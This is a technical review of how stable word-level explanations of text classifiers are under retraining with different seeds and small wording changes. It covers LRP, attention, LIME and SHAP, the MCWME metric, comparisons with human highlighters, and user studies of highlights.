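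Passing only means that 1,000 articles are too few to distinguish the best model from the worst. Bogaert and colleagues point out that a larger test set would expose smaller differences, so researchers would have to train more models to find 100 equivalent ones. Models with similar accuracies can still disagree on individual texts. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example in which two seeds both reach 60% accuracy but only 20% of their predictions match, the smallest overlap possible with two labels. Comparing explanations only on texts that the models label the same way removes this source of disagreement.

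Bogaert and colleagues used Chefer's version of LRP to explain two news articles of 49 and 51 tokens. They joined the explanations from 50 models into one long vector, did the same for another 50 models, and correlated the two vectors. Each explanation in the first vector lines up with one in the second, so the result is close to the average correlation between pairs of models. The researchers repeated this with 10,000 different pairs of vectors to get confidence intervals.

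Across all 200 models, the correlation was 0.15 for the first article (interval 0.09 to 0.21) and 0.39 for the second (interval 0.34 to 0.45). Identical explanations would give 1 and unrelated ones 0. Restricting the comparison to models with closer or higher accuracies made little difference. Over six such subsets, the correlations stayed between 0.12 and 0.18 for the first article and between 0.34 and 0.47 for the second, so differences in accuracy can't account for most of the variation.

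The intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of texts. Two articles from the same class and of almost the same length differed by more than a factor of two, so the result for a third would be hard to predict. Both were also much shorter than the average news article in the collection (360 tokens).

For example, all three models correctly classified a news article about a political motion, but their explanations differed. With the first two seeds, the high scores went to punctuation, quotation marks, conjunctions and the first words of clauses. With the third, they went to nouns such as "partis" (parties), "gouvernement" (government) and "l'Union européenne". Someone who saw only the first or second explanation would conclude that the classifier recognises news by its sentence structure, while the third suggests that it responds to political subject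 matter.

Bogaert and colleagues imagine the same thing in an automated legal judgment. A single explanation given to the person on trial would be partly arbitrary, even if plausible, because an equally accurate model could have produced a different one.

For contrast, they trained a logistic regression on 19 features of French prose, including the share of adjectives, first-person pronouns, quotation marks and long words. Training always leads to the same solution, so the explanations never change. The model was 88.9% accurate, about four points worse than the weakest CamemBERT model. Its explanations are also incomplete, because two of the features, vocabulary variety and average word length, describe the whole article, and scores for individual words cannot represent them.

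### From a signal-to-noise ratio to MCWME

A box plot for every word shows how 100 explanations vary, but comparing many texts requires a single number. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, examined two candidates. The older one is a signal-to-noise ratio. If $a_{s,w}$ is the score of word $w$ in the explanation of the model with seed $s$, then

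$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathrm{E}_s[a_{s,w}]\big)}{\mathrm{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(a_{s,w})\big]}$$

The numerator is large when some words stand out in the average explanation, and the denominator is large when the scores of individual words vary a lot between seeds.

The signal-to-noise ratio measures the noise of each word separately, so it can miss whether models agree on how the words compare. Suppose two models explain a four-word text with the scores (3, 3, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 0, 0). Swapping the two models' scores for the second and fourth words gives (3, 1, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 2). The average is still (2, 2, 1, 1) and each word's two scores still differ by 2, so the ratio does not change. But the correlation between the two explanations falls from 1, which is complete agreement on how the words compare, to −0.6.

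Correlation also has a weakness, because it doesn't change when the second model in the original pair gives every word 2 points less than the first. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert accept this limitation and recommend correlation for comparing texts and models, with box plots to show what happens to individual words. The signal-to-noise ratio has other drawbacks, because it grows without limit as the noise approaches zero and counts small errors in the estimated average as signal.

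The resulting measure is the MCWME, the mean correlation of each explanation with the average of the others. With three models and four words, the calculation looks like this:

| Explanation | Average of the other two | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0.45, 0.55, 0, 0) | 0.55 |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) | 0.76 |
| (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0.85, 0.15, 0, 0) | −0.06 |

The MCWME is the mean of the last column, about 0.42. Leaving each explanation out of its own average matters a lot with so few models. If the average included all three explanations, the third would have a correlation of 0.43 with it instead of −0.06, because it would be partly correlated with itself.

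Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert refine this method by converting each correlation $\rho$ to $\operatorname{arctanh}(\rho)$, averaging the converted values and converting the result back, which would give 0.48 here. The conversion brings the values closer to a normal distribution, which makes a confidence interval easy to compute. That interval narrows as the number of models grows, even if their explanations disagree badly, because it measures uncertainty about the average rather than how much individual explanations vary around it.

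### What an MCWME of 0.7 means

The three pairs of explanations in the example have correlations of 0.99, −0.12 and 0.02, with a mean of 0.30. The MCWME of 0.42 is higher, and this is generally so. Suppose every explanation consists of a shared pattern, whose variance across the words is $V$, plus independent noise with variance $N$. Two explanations have only the pattern in common, so their correlation is

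$$r = \frac{V}{V+N}$$

In the average of many explanations, the noise has almost cancelled out and little more than the pattern remains. The correlation of a single explanation with that average is therefore

$$\frac{V}{\sqrt{(V+N)\,V}} = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V+N}} = \sqrt{r}$$

With many models, an MCWME of 0.7 thus corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between any two of them. The news articles' correlations of 0.15 and 0.39 would become MCWMEs of roughly 0.39 and 0.63. Without this conversion, the explanations in the later studies will look more stable than they are when compared with those in the first. The pairwise figure also matters to users, who normally have one model and one explanation, because it is closer to what they would experience if they retrained the model.

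The same relation holds when the differences between models aren't random noise. In the earlier example with "superb" and "wonderful", the average pairwise correlation is 0.52, and its square root, 0.72, is the MCWME. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert acknowledge that the explanations of their models might also form clusters.

The researchers tried the measure on the news and opinion task with two kinds of CamemBERT classifier. For one kind, they fine-tuned the whole network, as is usual. For the other, they froze the encoder and trained only the classification head, so all 100 models processed the text identically up to the last few layers. The explanations of the frozen models varied much less. For one 51-word text, they kept only the seven highest scores in each explanation. Across the 100 frozen models, these scores fell on just ten different words, while across the fully fine-tuned models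 they fell on most of the words in the text.

Explanations would be expected to vary less with a frozen encoder, since training then changes far fewer weights. The comparison is still useful because both cases used the same attribution method and text. The explanations became more alike when the networks did, which suggests that much of the variation comes from differences between the networks.

### Sentences in which one word decides the label

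Loncour and colleagues ran three experiments with MCWME. The first used 10,000 ten-word English sentences in two classes, which were identical except that one had the name "John" where the other had "James". The name is the marker word, since nothing else in a sentence helps to predict its label. They fine-tuned 200 RoBERTa models with different seeds, selected 100 equivalent ones, all with 100% accuracy, and measured how stable the explanations were for 80 texts.

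The MCWME was close to 1, and LRP gave a high score only to the name. Loncour and colleagues write that this "strengthens our confidence" that LRP is reasonably faithful. Loncour's (2025) master's thesis on the same questions, *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, reports an even clearer result. In each of 100 such texts, the name had the highest score in all 100 models' explanations.

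However, an MCWME near 1 is little evidence that the scores of the other nine words are stable, because one high score can dominate the calculation. If the name scored 1, the others scored 0, and every score had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the order of the other nine words would be pure chance. Two explanations would still have a correlation of about 0.97, and the MCWME would be about 0.99.

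The researchers then shuffled the words in each sentence and repeated the procedure. The models were again 100% accurate, but the explanations were slightly less stable for all but one of the texts. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the models pick up small, useless relations between words, which affect the LRP scores. In the thesis, explanations were also slightly less stable for 50-word sentences than for ten-word sentences. Loncour attributes this to the small scores that LRP gives to irrelevant words, since longer texts contain more of these words.

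In the second experiment, "John" still marked one class, but a random word replaced the name in the other, so only the absence of "John" identified that class. The models could still learn the task perfectly, but for the class without a name, the MCWME fell to about 0.7, which corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.5. Any method that divides a prediction among the words present has this problem, because the reason for the classification is a missing word, which cannot receive a score.

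Surprisingly, the MCWME stayed as high as 0.7. One might expect values near zero if the class had no marker for the explanations to highlight. Loncour and colleagues found that the highest average scores tended to fall on words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replacement. In the thesis, the replacement itself received the highest score. Replacing a name with a random word usually makes the sentence ungrammatical, and the models had apparently learned to use the word that didn't fit as a marker of the class.

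To avoid this, Loncour deleted the name from 50-word texts instead of replacing it. The scores no longer concentrated around the gap, but the MCWME still averaged about 0.6, and the lowest values were about 0.45. So explanations can agree moderately well across 100 models even when no word in the text is a good reason for the prediction. This makes moderate agreement on a real text hard to interpret, since some of it may be unrelated to evidence in the text.

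### Are explanations of easier tasks more stable?

The third experiment by Loncour and colleagues used real texts. One task was to tell astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts, and the other was to tell news articles from opinion articles. Accuracy was 99.8% on the abstracts and about 96% on the articles. The explanations were clearly more stable for the abstracts.

The researchers suspect the abstracts are easier because the two fields use different vocabularies, while recognising an opinion piece requires a better understanding of how the words relate to each other. They acknowledge that text length or language may also play a part. The abstracts were in English and averaged 148 tokens, against 339 for the French articles. The classifiers also used different encoders, RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French.

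Loncour's thesis had compared two tasks that were more alike in these respects. One was again to tell news from opinion, with the articles cut to at most 100 tokens, and the other was to tell favourable from unfavourable French film reviews of about 50 words. Both used CamemBERT. Accuracy was 90.9% on the articles and 87.5% on the reviews, so the reviews were harder, but the explanations were about equally stable for both tasks. For the reviews, the MCWME was around 0.5, no better than for many of the texts from which Loncour had deleted the name. He concluded that difficulty and stability are "decoupled".

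Two tasks that differ by 3.4 percentage points in accuracy can't establish that in general. The sentences without a marker are better evidence, because the models classified them perfectly and the explanations were still unstable. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee stable explanations, but difficulty could still have some effect. The thesis is not entirely consistent on this point, since after the marker-word experiment Loncour blamed the task's difficulty for the unstable explanations that Bogaert and colleagues had found.

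The stability of an explanation may depend on whether the text contains words that every successful model has to use, such as "John", rather than on accuracy. This would suggest that opinion pieces, with their stronger language, have more stable explanations than news. Loncour expected this too, but found the opposite. He suggests that news follows a more standard form, and that an opinion piece may contain so many telling words that different models rely on different ones.

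The abstracts make that suggestion harder to accept. They are full of specialist terms, any of which might identify the field, but their explanations were more stable than those of the articles. Perhaps nearly all the models use nearly all of these terms, but nobody has tested this. The obvious experiment would be to insert one, two or five marker words into otherwise identical texts and compare the stability of the explanations. Loncour recommends studying the number of markers as a next step.

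### A correlation of 0.96 for attention

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report a much more reassuring result in *The Attribution Impossibility*, which is mainly about a proof that limits what stable rankings can achieve. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on 2,000 sentences from the film-review collection SST-2 with five different seeds. They scored each token by averaging the attention it received over all the attention heads and layers. On ten test sentences, the token rankings had a mean Spearman correlation between models of 0.956 after one pass through the training data and 0.965 after three.

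Attention's score of 0.96, against 0.15 and 0.39 for LRP, does not show that attention is the more reliable method. Attention averaged over the whole network does not explain a particular class, since it ignores the classification head and would be the same if the head's two outputs were swapped. It mostly reflects patterns the encoder learned before fine-tuning, and all five models started from the same encoder. Chefer's version of LRP depends on the gradient of the predicted class's score, so it can detect differences between classifiers that average attention would miss.

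The amount of training also differed. With 2,000 sentences in batches of 16, one pass takes 125 weight updates. The CamemBERT models in the first study went through 8,000 articles twice in batches of four, a total of 4,000 updates, which gave the networks more opportunity to diverge. Caraker and colleagues also added random noise directly to DistilBERT's attention weights, changing them more than fine-tuning had. Across ten such copies, the correlation fell to 0.637.

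Even in the DistilBERT experiment, where the average was high, there were some important reversals. The order of 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs was unstable, meaning it flipped more than 10% of the time. The order of "not" and "bad" flipped 40% of the time, and that of "particularly" and "sharp" flipped 60% of the time.

A rank correlation over a whole text can stay high while the most important word changes, as happened in the "superb" and "wonderful" review. Caraker and colleagues found the same on a larger scale with 50 decision-tree models trained on newsgroup posts, using weighted word counts as input. The mean Spearman correlation between the models' rankings was 0.905, but the top word was unstable in 60% of the posts and the top three words in 91%. A user who looks only at the darkest-shaded words would notice the instability far more often than the correlation suggests.

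### Is stability a reason to trust LRP?

The marker-word experiment supports LRP because the right answer was known. A model that is always right about these sentences must be using the name, so an explanation that ignored the name would have been unfaithful. Loncour designed the experiment as an attempt to refute LRP, and LRP passed, which rules out a gross failure. The stability of the explanations adds no support, since a method that always favoured the first word would have been just as stable. The experiment could not show whether LRP divides the credit correctly among several useful words, because each sentence had only one.

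Loncour also found that when the sentences ended in a full stop, the last word and its full stop together scored clearly higher than the last word did without one, although punctuation cannot help to tell "John" from "James". He therefore removed the full stops from his other artificial texts. Earlier research had found that attention heads tend to focus on punctuation when they have nothing useful to compute, so the score may accurately reflect where the attention went, but it is still misleading for someone who wants to know why the model chose the label. The same effect may also explain why two of the three models' explanations emphasised punctuation in the news article.

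Explanations can therefore agree across seeds because the models rely on the same evidence, because they share an encoder, or because the attribution method itself tends to favour certain words and positions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) studies this last tendency. Across ten seeds, it was more consistent for some methods than for others. An MCWME of 0.6 for texts without any marker is what one would expect if such shared biases produced part of the agreement.

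Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion, that a method is unreliable if its explanations differ between seeds. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) argues that models that start from the same encoder and reach similarly high accuracy presumably use comparable features, so a reliable method should highlight the same parts of the input for all of them. That is reasonable if the task can be solved in only one way, but on ordinary text the models can rely on different features, so faithful explanations can differ too. Loncour makes this point and doubts that faithfulness requires stability.

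The evidence so far favours the view that the networks themselves differ. Freezing most of the network made the explanations more stable, and Madhyastha and Jain saw large differences between seeds with three methods that work quite differently from LRP. But LRP could still be adding errors of its own, for instance by magnifying small differences between networks. Bogaert and colleagues also raise the possibility that a large model uses features that one score per word cannot represent, and that forcing them into that format makes the scores more sensitive to chance. They suggest testing this by checking whether simpler models have more stable explanations.

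They also found an indirect sign that LRP's scores contain real information, at least when pooled across several models. They computed explanations of 1,000 articles with ten equivalent models and collected the words that ranked among the top 100 for at least five models. For news, these included verbs that introduce quotations, days of the week and "AFP", a press agency. For opinion, they included "bref" (in short), "certes" (of course) and the exclamation mark. The researchers turned patterns like these into nine new features for their logistic regression. Its accuracy on articles from another newspaper, *Le Soir*, rose significantly, from 76.8% to 80.6%.

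So the pooled scores pointed to differences between news and opinion that held beyond the original source. However, people chose the features after reading the lists, and they might have found similar ones by counting words in the two classes. The gain also doesn't measure whether one model's explanation of one article is correct, which is what a user normally needs to know.

A more direct check would be to delete the top-scoring words in model 1's explanation from the text, see how far the outputs of models 1 and 3 fall, and then repeat this with model 3's explanation. For the two linear models of the "superb" review, deleting a model's own top word lowers its output by 0.9, while deleting the other model's top word lowers it by only 0.1. If retrained classifiers behaved like this, the differences between their explanations would reflect real differences between the networks. If deleting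 the other model's top words lowered each model's output just as much, LRP's rankings would overstate how much the models differ. The retraining studies of LRP measured how much the explanations differ but did not run this test.

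## Comparing the variation with that of human readers

An MCWME of 0.6 is hard to judge as high or low without a comparison. One possible comparison is with how much human explanations vary, since people who reach the same verdict also give different reasons for it. *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire et al., 2026) compares readers with retrained models on the task of telling news from opinion.

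### Forty-two readers and a hundred models

The texts were the openings of French-language articles from four Belgian news outlets, each 69 to 129 tokens long. Twenty-six journalism students read 60 of them. For each text, they chose a class and highlighted the words that led them to it in yellow (slightly important), orange (important) or red (very important). All 26 students chose the same class for only 16 of the 60 texts. The researchers drew ten of these 16 at random, five news and five opinion, and gave them to 16 more readers from various professions.

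They also fine-tuned CamemBERT on 8,000 articles with 100 different seeds and explained the predictions with Chefer's version of LRP, which Bogaert and colleagues had used in the study of 200 models. To put both kinds of explanation on one scale, they scored unmarked words 0 and coloured words 0.33, 0.66 or 1. They calculated the MCWME only from explanations of the correct label, so that all the explanations they compared for a text justified the same label.

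The excerpts probably make the readers look more alike than ordinary articles would, because 26 people had already agreed on the excerpts' classes. Even so, six of the 16 later readers mistook one of the news excerpts for opinion.

### Agreement on one word and on all words

The researchers calculated the MCWME once with all the words and once with only the top word of each explanation, setting the other scores to zero. Models agreed more than readers when all the words counted. Both groups agreed less on the top word, but the drop was so much larger for the models that they then agreed less than the readers. The researchers had expected the readers to vary less than the models, but concluded that model explanations are "not systematically more variable than human ones".

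Readers and LRP also distributed importance differently. Readers marked a few long passages and left the rest blank, and they used red most often and yellow least. LRP spread relevance over many words, but most scores were low and only a few were high. The explanations from a hundred models can therefore be fairly similar overall but differ in which word ranks first.

The explanations assigned some relevance to the first and last tokens of sentences, which did not stand out in the readers' highlights. Loncour and colleagues had found a similar pattern in artificial sentences without a marker word. Agreement on these positions raises the MCWME but probably does not reflect agreement about what makes a text news or opinion.

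With all the words included, the models' MCWME levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. If the differences between models behave like random noise, two models' explanations correlate at about 0.36 to 0.64 for news and only 0.16 to 0.25 for opinion. An MCWME of 0.4 to 0.5 is clearly not much agreement. It is even lower than the average of 0.6 that Loncour found for texts from which he had deleted the only useful word, although the texts also differed in other ways.

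Readers showed the opposite tendency and were slightly more consistent on opinion pieces. The researchers suggest that opinion pieces contain clear signs of subjectivity, while the more neutral style of news gives readers fewer obvious cues. In one opinion excerpt, readers favoured verbs that convey a judgement, such as "gausser" (mock) and "riposter" (retaliate), while LRP gave more relevance to connectives such as "toutefois" (however) and "car" (because). Readers and LRP agreed more on one of the news excerpts, where both emphasised quotation marks and phrases like "a-t-il indiqué sur Twitter" (he said on Twitter).

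The researchers also used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map, to check whether the models' explanations formed separate clusters. They saw no clear clusters, which makes a simple split into two groups less likely, though they think the question deserves more work.

### An excerpt that split the models

All 42 readers called one of the excerpts opinion, but only 43 of the 100 models did, and the other 57 called it news. The models were trained on much longer texts, which may have made a short opening harder for them to classify.

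The highest-scoring words of the two groups of models hardly overlapped. "Raison", from "avoir raison de" (to be right to), most often came first for the models that chose opinion, and was also the readers' most important word. "Autorise" (authorises), the main verb of the only quoted sentence, most often came first for the models that chose news, and "confie" (confides), which introduces the quotation, also scored highly. Both lists make sense, since quotations are common in news reports.

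The two groups of models may have relied on different words, but the difference could also come from which class was explained. The researchers explained the class that each model predicted, so 43 explanations show which words favoured opinion and 57 show which favoured news. A single model that scored the two classes almost equally might produce both lists if the researchers explained each class in turn. Explaining the opinion score of all 100 models would show how much the models themselves differ.

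### Sorting the scores into four levels

Readers could choose only four levels of importance, while LRP scores can take any value between 0 and 1. The researchers therefore sorted the LRP scores into four levels too, in two ways. The linear version divides the scale at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The human-aligned version sets the cutoffs separately for each text, so that each level contains as many words as the readers gave it.

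Linear sorting raised the models' agreement on the top word and lowered their agreement on all words, which brought both figures closer to the readers'. Human-aligned sorting narrowed the gap further. But the researchers warn that sorting creates ties, which can raise correlations mechanically.

A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two models give a four-word text the scores (0.95, 0.90, 0, 0) and (0.90, 0.95, 0, 0). They almost agree, but keeping only the top word leaves (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), which have a correlation of −0.33. After sorting, the first two words are red in both explanations and tie for first place. When words tie, the researchers make one version of the explanation for each tied word, with only that word kept. They correlate each version with the average of the other explanation's versions, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and take the mean of these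 correlations. The correlation rises to 0.58, although the models and their LRP scores are the same.

The same arithmetic probably also raised the readers' scores in the original comparison. A reader who marks a whole phrase in red creates a tie between all its words, while unsorted LRP scores rarely tie. Part of the readers' lead on the most important word may therefore come from the highlighting tool rather than from closer agreement about the text.

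Human-aligned sorting also has a practical limit, since people must highlight a text before anyone can choose the cuts for it. The researchers see it as a way to make explanations more plausible without making them less faithful, but they did not test faithfulness, and sorting discards information about which words scored higher than others.

### Is human disagreement the right standard?

The argument for comparing models with human readers is that it keeps us from expecting too much agreement between models. If competent readers point to different words to justify an obvious verdict, the text probably contains several good reasons for it, and accurate models need not all use the same ones.

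But the 42 readers were different people with different training and reading habits, while the 100 models were near copies that differed only in their seeds. One would expect near copies to differ much less than different people do, so it is not very reassuring if their explanations vary about as much. A closer human equivalent would be one reader explaining the same excerpt again after a few months, but each reader in the study explained each excerpt only once.

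Whether the models choose the same words as people is also a separate question from how much they vary compared with people, and it tests only plausibility. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) point out that a mismatch with human explanations may not be the method's fault, because the model may be inaccurate or may reason differently from people.

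In an experiment with fake product reviews, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to rate LRP highlights and written explanations from a language model. The written explanations scored higher on measures such as understandability, satisfaction and trust. But the prompt left out the LRP scores and told the language model to judge the review itself, justifying its verdict with cues that people use, such as exaggerated praise. The participants thus preferred explanations that were plausible because they matched human reasoning, whether or not the classifier had used the same cues.

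### What readers gain from highlighted words

Another way to judge explanations is by whether they help people predict what a classifier will do or notice when it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection still applies, because a useful explanation need not be faithful. But if highlights don't help readers at all, making them more stable would be of little use to those readers.

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tested this with classifiers that detect text written by ChatGPT. The 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, first saw a classifier's decisions on some documents and predicted its decisions on others. They then saw explanations of the decisions in the first set and predicted those in the second set again. With SHAP, their accuracy rose from 75.5% to 77.8%, not a significant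 change. With LIME, it fell significantly, from 74.1% to 64.4%, yet participants rated LIME the most useful of the three methods in the study.

LIME was also much less stable than SHAP when the researchers ran each method five times on the same text. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, LIME scored 0.14 and SHAP 0.70. The instability may not explain the participants' errors, because LIME also showed them only ten words per document, while SHAP scored every word. SHAP did not produce a significant improvement either, despite being more stable.

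The results for spotting errors are no more encouraging. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Participants saw GPT-4's verdicts, which were right in 80% of cases. Highlighting the relevant words raised the tutors' average accuracy from 70.3% to 70.7% and the other participants' from 74.2% to 76.2%, but the effect was not significant. When GPT-4 was wrong, highlights made no significant difference to how often people followed it. Highlights also roughly doubled the time people spent on each text, from about 6 seconds to 12. GPT-4 chose the highlighted words, so the experiment tests highlighting as a format rather than any attribution method.

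Perhaps highlights would help more if they were known to be correct. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a simulated classifier, so they knew which part of the input decided each label. The inputs were curves rather than texts, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The highlighted region overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did well above chance. If the same holds for text, highlights can be wrong enough to mislead readers, but correcting them will not be enough to make every reader good at predicting the classifier's decisions.

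Readers may learn more from a summary of many texts than from highlights on one text at a time. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), people guessed how a BERT model would classify genuine and fake hotel reviews. Participants guessed right 57.1% of the time after training without highlights, 56.4% after training with LIME and 56.6% after training with integrated gradients. They also tried to edit reviews to change the model's classification. Those who had trained without explanations succeeded on 12.4% of the test reviews.

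Another group saw highlights based on a simple linear model that imitated BERT, along with the 20 words that the linear model found most indicative of each class. They succeeded on 31.6%, although they guessed BERT's classifications no better than people who had seen no explanations. The word lists that Bogaert and colleagues pooled from ten models were a similar kind of summary.

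## Changing the text slightly while the prediction stays the same

Explanations of retrained models can differ without any of them being wrong, so a stricter test keeps the same model and changes only a few words of the text. If one patient writes that a rash "gets worse" in winter and another writes that it "becomes worse", and the classifier predicts the same illness for both, most people would expect the two explanations to match.

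Some researchers use a program to search for the small edit to a text that changes the explanation most. Others reword texts without looking at the explanation, for instance by swapping in random synonyms. A search shows how badly an explanation method can fail, but ordinary rewording is closer to what a user would encounter, so a poor result in a search doesn't mean that everyday explanations are equally fragile.

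### Dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the text

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, looked for the edit that moved the attribution as far as possible without changing the label. They measured the movement as

$$d = \frac{1-r}{2}$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the scores before and after the edit. The distance is 0 when the scores follow the same pattern, 0.5 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are exact opposites.

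A large distance means little if the edit has produced a text with a different meaning. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore divided it by the size of the edit:

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde s}\ \frac{d\big(A(\tilde s),\,A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde s,\,s)}$$

Here $A(s)$ is the attribution for the text $s$, and $\tilde s$ is any similar text that gets the same label. The distance in meaning, $d_s$, usually comes from a sentence encoder, a network that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The ratio resembles the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the largest change in output per unit of change in input. A high $k$ means a tiny edit can change the explanation a lot.

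One of their examples is a news item about Intel's plan to "introduce a chip". One altered version says "launch a specification" and another says "insert a dies". The attributions for the two versions correlated almost equally with those for the original, at 0.27 and 0.28. But the fluent version had an encoder similarity of 0.98 to the original and the clumsy one 0.91, so $k$ was 20 for the first and 4 for the second. By this ratio, the fluent edit is the more serious failure because a reader is less likely to notice it.

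The ratio can also exaggerate how unstable an explanation is. If an edit changes the meaning by only 0.002 and the two explanations still correlate at 0.9, then $d$ is 0.05 and $k$ is 25. This is worse than the Intel example, although a reader would see nearly the same highlights. The ratio also depends on the encoder's similarity score, which can be high even when the meanings differ, as with a chip and a specification. It is safer to read $k$ together with the correlation.

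Because no program can try every possible edit, a search gives only a lower bound on $k$. One bad edit proves that an explanation is fragile, but an explanation may still be fragile if the search finds none. Proving stability would take a mathematical guarantee that covers all the edits at once.

### What the searches found

In the study that introduced the search, Ivankay and colleagues tested six kinds of classifier, including BERT and RoBERTa, on five English datasets of news and reviews. They explained the predictions with gradients, integrated gradients, and attention where the network had it. The search replaced up to 40% of the words with near-synonyms and rejected any replacement that changed the predicted label.

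For every combination of classifier, dataset and method, the search lowered the correlation between the attributions more than random synonyms did. No classifier was clearly more robust than the others under gradients or integrated gradients. The attention weights of transformers were somewhat more robust, though in BERT they changed more in later layers than in earlier ones.

Some of the replacement words were not close synonyms. In a film review, "excitement" became "arousal" and "power" became "wattage", and the correlation fell to 0.18. In a news item about the American defence secretary, "rumsfeld" became "clinton", and the correlation fell to −0.07 while the classifier's confidence only dropped from 0.99 to 0.97. A faithful explanation might well change when the text names a different politician.

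Edits designed for one classifier or attribution method also disturbed others, although less than edits designed for the target itself. Ivankay and colleagues compiled fixed lists of frequent replacements that lowered the correlations without access to the target model. The lists included "good" to "decent", "great" to "whopping" and "oil" to "tar". If the same edit disturbs several methods, it may be changing something that the networks respond to, rather than exploiting a quirk of one method. Replacing "oil" with "tar", for example, slightly changes what an article is about.

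In their later study, Ivankay and colleagues used a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. This raised $k$ by about 30% to 50% over the earlier search in most cases when a sentence encoder measured the edit. The increase was 50% to 150% when the edit was measured by how much less probable the altered text was under another language model. The thesis *Estimating and Improving the Robustness of Attributions in Text* reports that attributions were also fragile on three biomedical datasets, and that training a network to resist such edits made its attributions more robust.

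*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) compares four kinds of edit. It uses integrated gradients to explain a RoBERTa model's predictions for 872 sentences from film reviews. An edit succeeds if the label stays the same but the cosine similarity between the explanations before and after the edit falls below a threshold, such as 0.6. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they have no pattern in common.

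| Edit | Sentences with a large change in explanation |
|---|---|
| Misspelling the highest-scoring word | 86.0% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 67.1% |
| Changing the grammatical form of words | 39.5% |
| Deleting low-scoring words | 32.1% |

The 86% highlighted in the study's abstract comes from misspelling the word that mattered most. In one sentence, "astounding" became "astoumding". A network that no longer recognises the word should rely more on the others, and Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that the misspelled word's score may have spread to the rest of the sentence. At the other extreme, deleting only the lowest-scoring word succeeded for 7% of the sentences. The method and the model were the same throughout, so neither figure measures the instability of integrated gradients in general.

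### LIME changes even when the text does not

With a sampling method such as LIME, part of the difference between the explanations of the original and edited texts comes from the random sampling rather than the edit. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this part separately. LIME works from copies of the text with words randomly removed, and they varied the number of copies from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared the resulting explanations with one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% for posts of about 11 words, 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms of about 29 words and 71.5% for film reviews of about 230 words.

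Long texts are harder for LIME because it must estimate more coefficients from the same number of copies. The random error in its estimates shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so nine times as many copies should cut it to about a third. Burger and colleagues point out that an earlier study of LIME used only 500 copies and so greatly overestimated the effect of edits. They used 4,500 for the film reviews and fewer for the shorter texts.

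They then compared running LIME again on the unchanged text, replacing random words, and letting a program search for the most disruptive replacements. The table shows the share of top words that stayed at the top, averaged over BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The top words are the five ranked highest for film reviews, the top three for symptoms and the top two for short posts.

| Texts | Same text, new run | Random replacements | Searched replacements |
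|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Symptom descriptions | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Short posts | 90% | 75% | 73% |

For film reviews, the searched edits removed 27% of the top words from LIME's explanation, but rerunning LIME on the identical text removed 17%, so most of the apparent effect was LIME's own noise. Random replacements removed hardly more than a rerun did, which suggests that ordinary rewording of a long review adds little to the existing instability.

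The short posts look different, with a loss of 25% from random replacements and only 10% from a new run. The gap could partly come from how the loss is counted, because a replaced word can't stay at the top of the list. If the random baseline could replace top words, three replacements in an 11-word post would remove any given word 27% of the time.

The search avoided this problem by leaving the top words alone. In one description of symptoms, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The predicted illness stayed the same, but "joint", in "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh. Both versions describe the same pain, so a reader would find the drop hard to justify.

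### When a synonym counts as a lost word

The problem of counting is the subject of a later study. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, asked how far the measure of similarity determines whether LIME looks unstable. In one example, a patient complains of heartburn, and the edited text says "puked" instead of "vomit" and "lots" instead of "lot". The six highest-ranked words before and after were:

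| Rank | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | heartburn |
| 2 | eat | choking |
| 3 | vomit | puked |
| 4 | choking | eat |
| 5 | feel | like |
| 6 | lot | pain |

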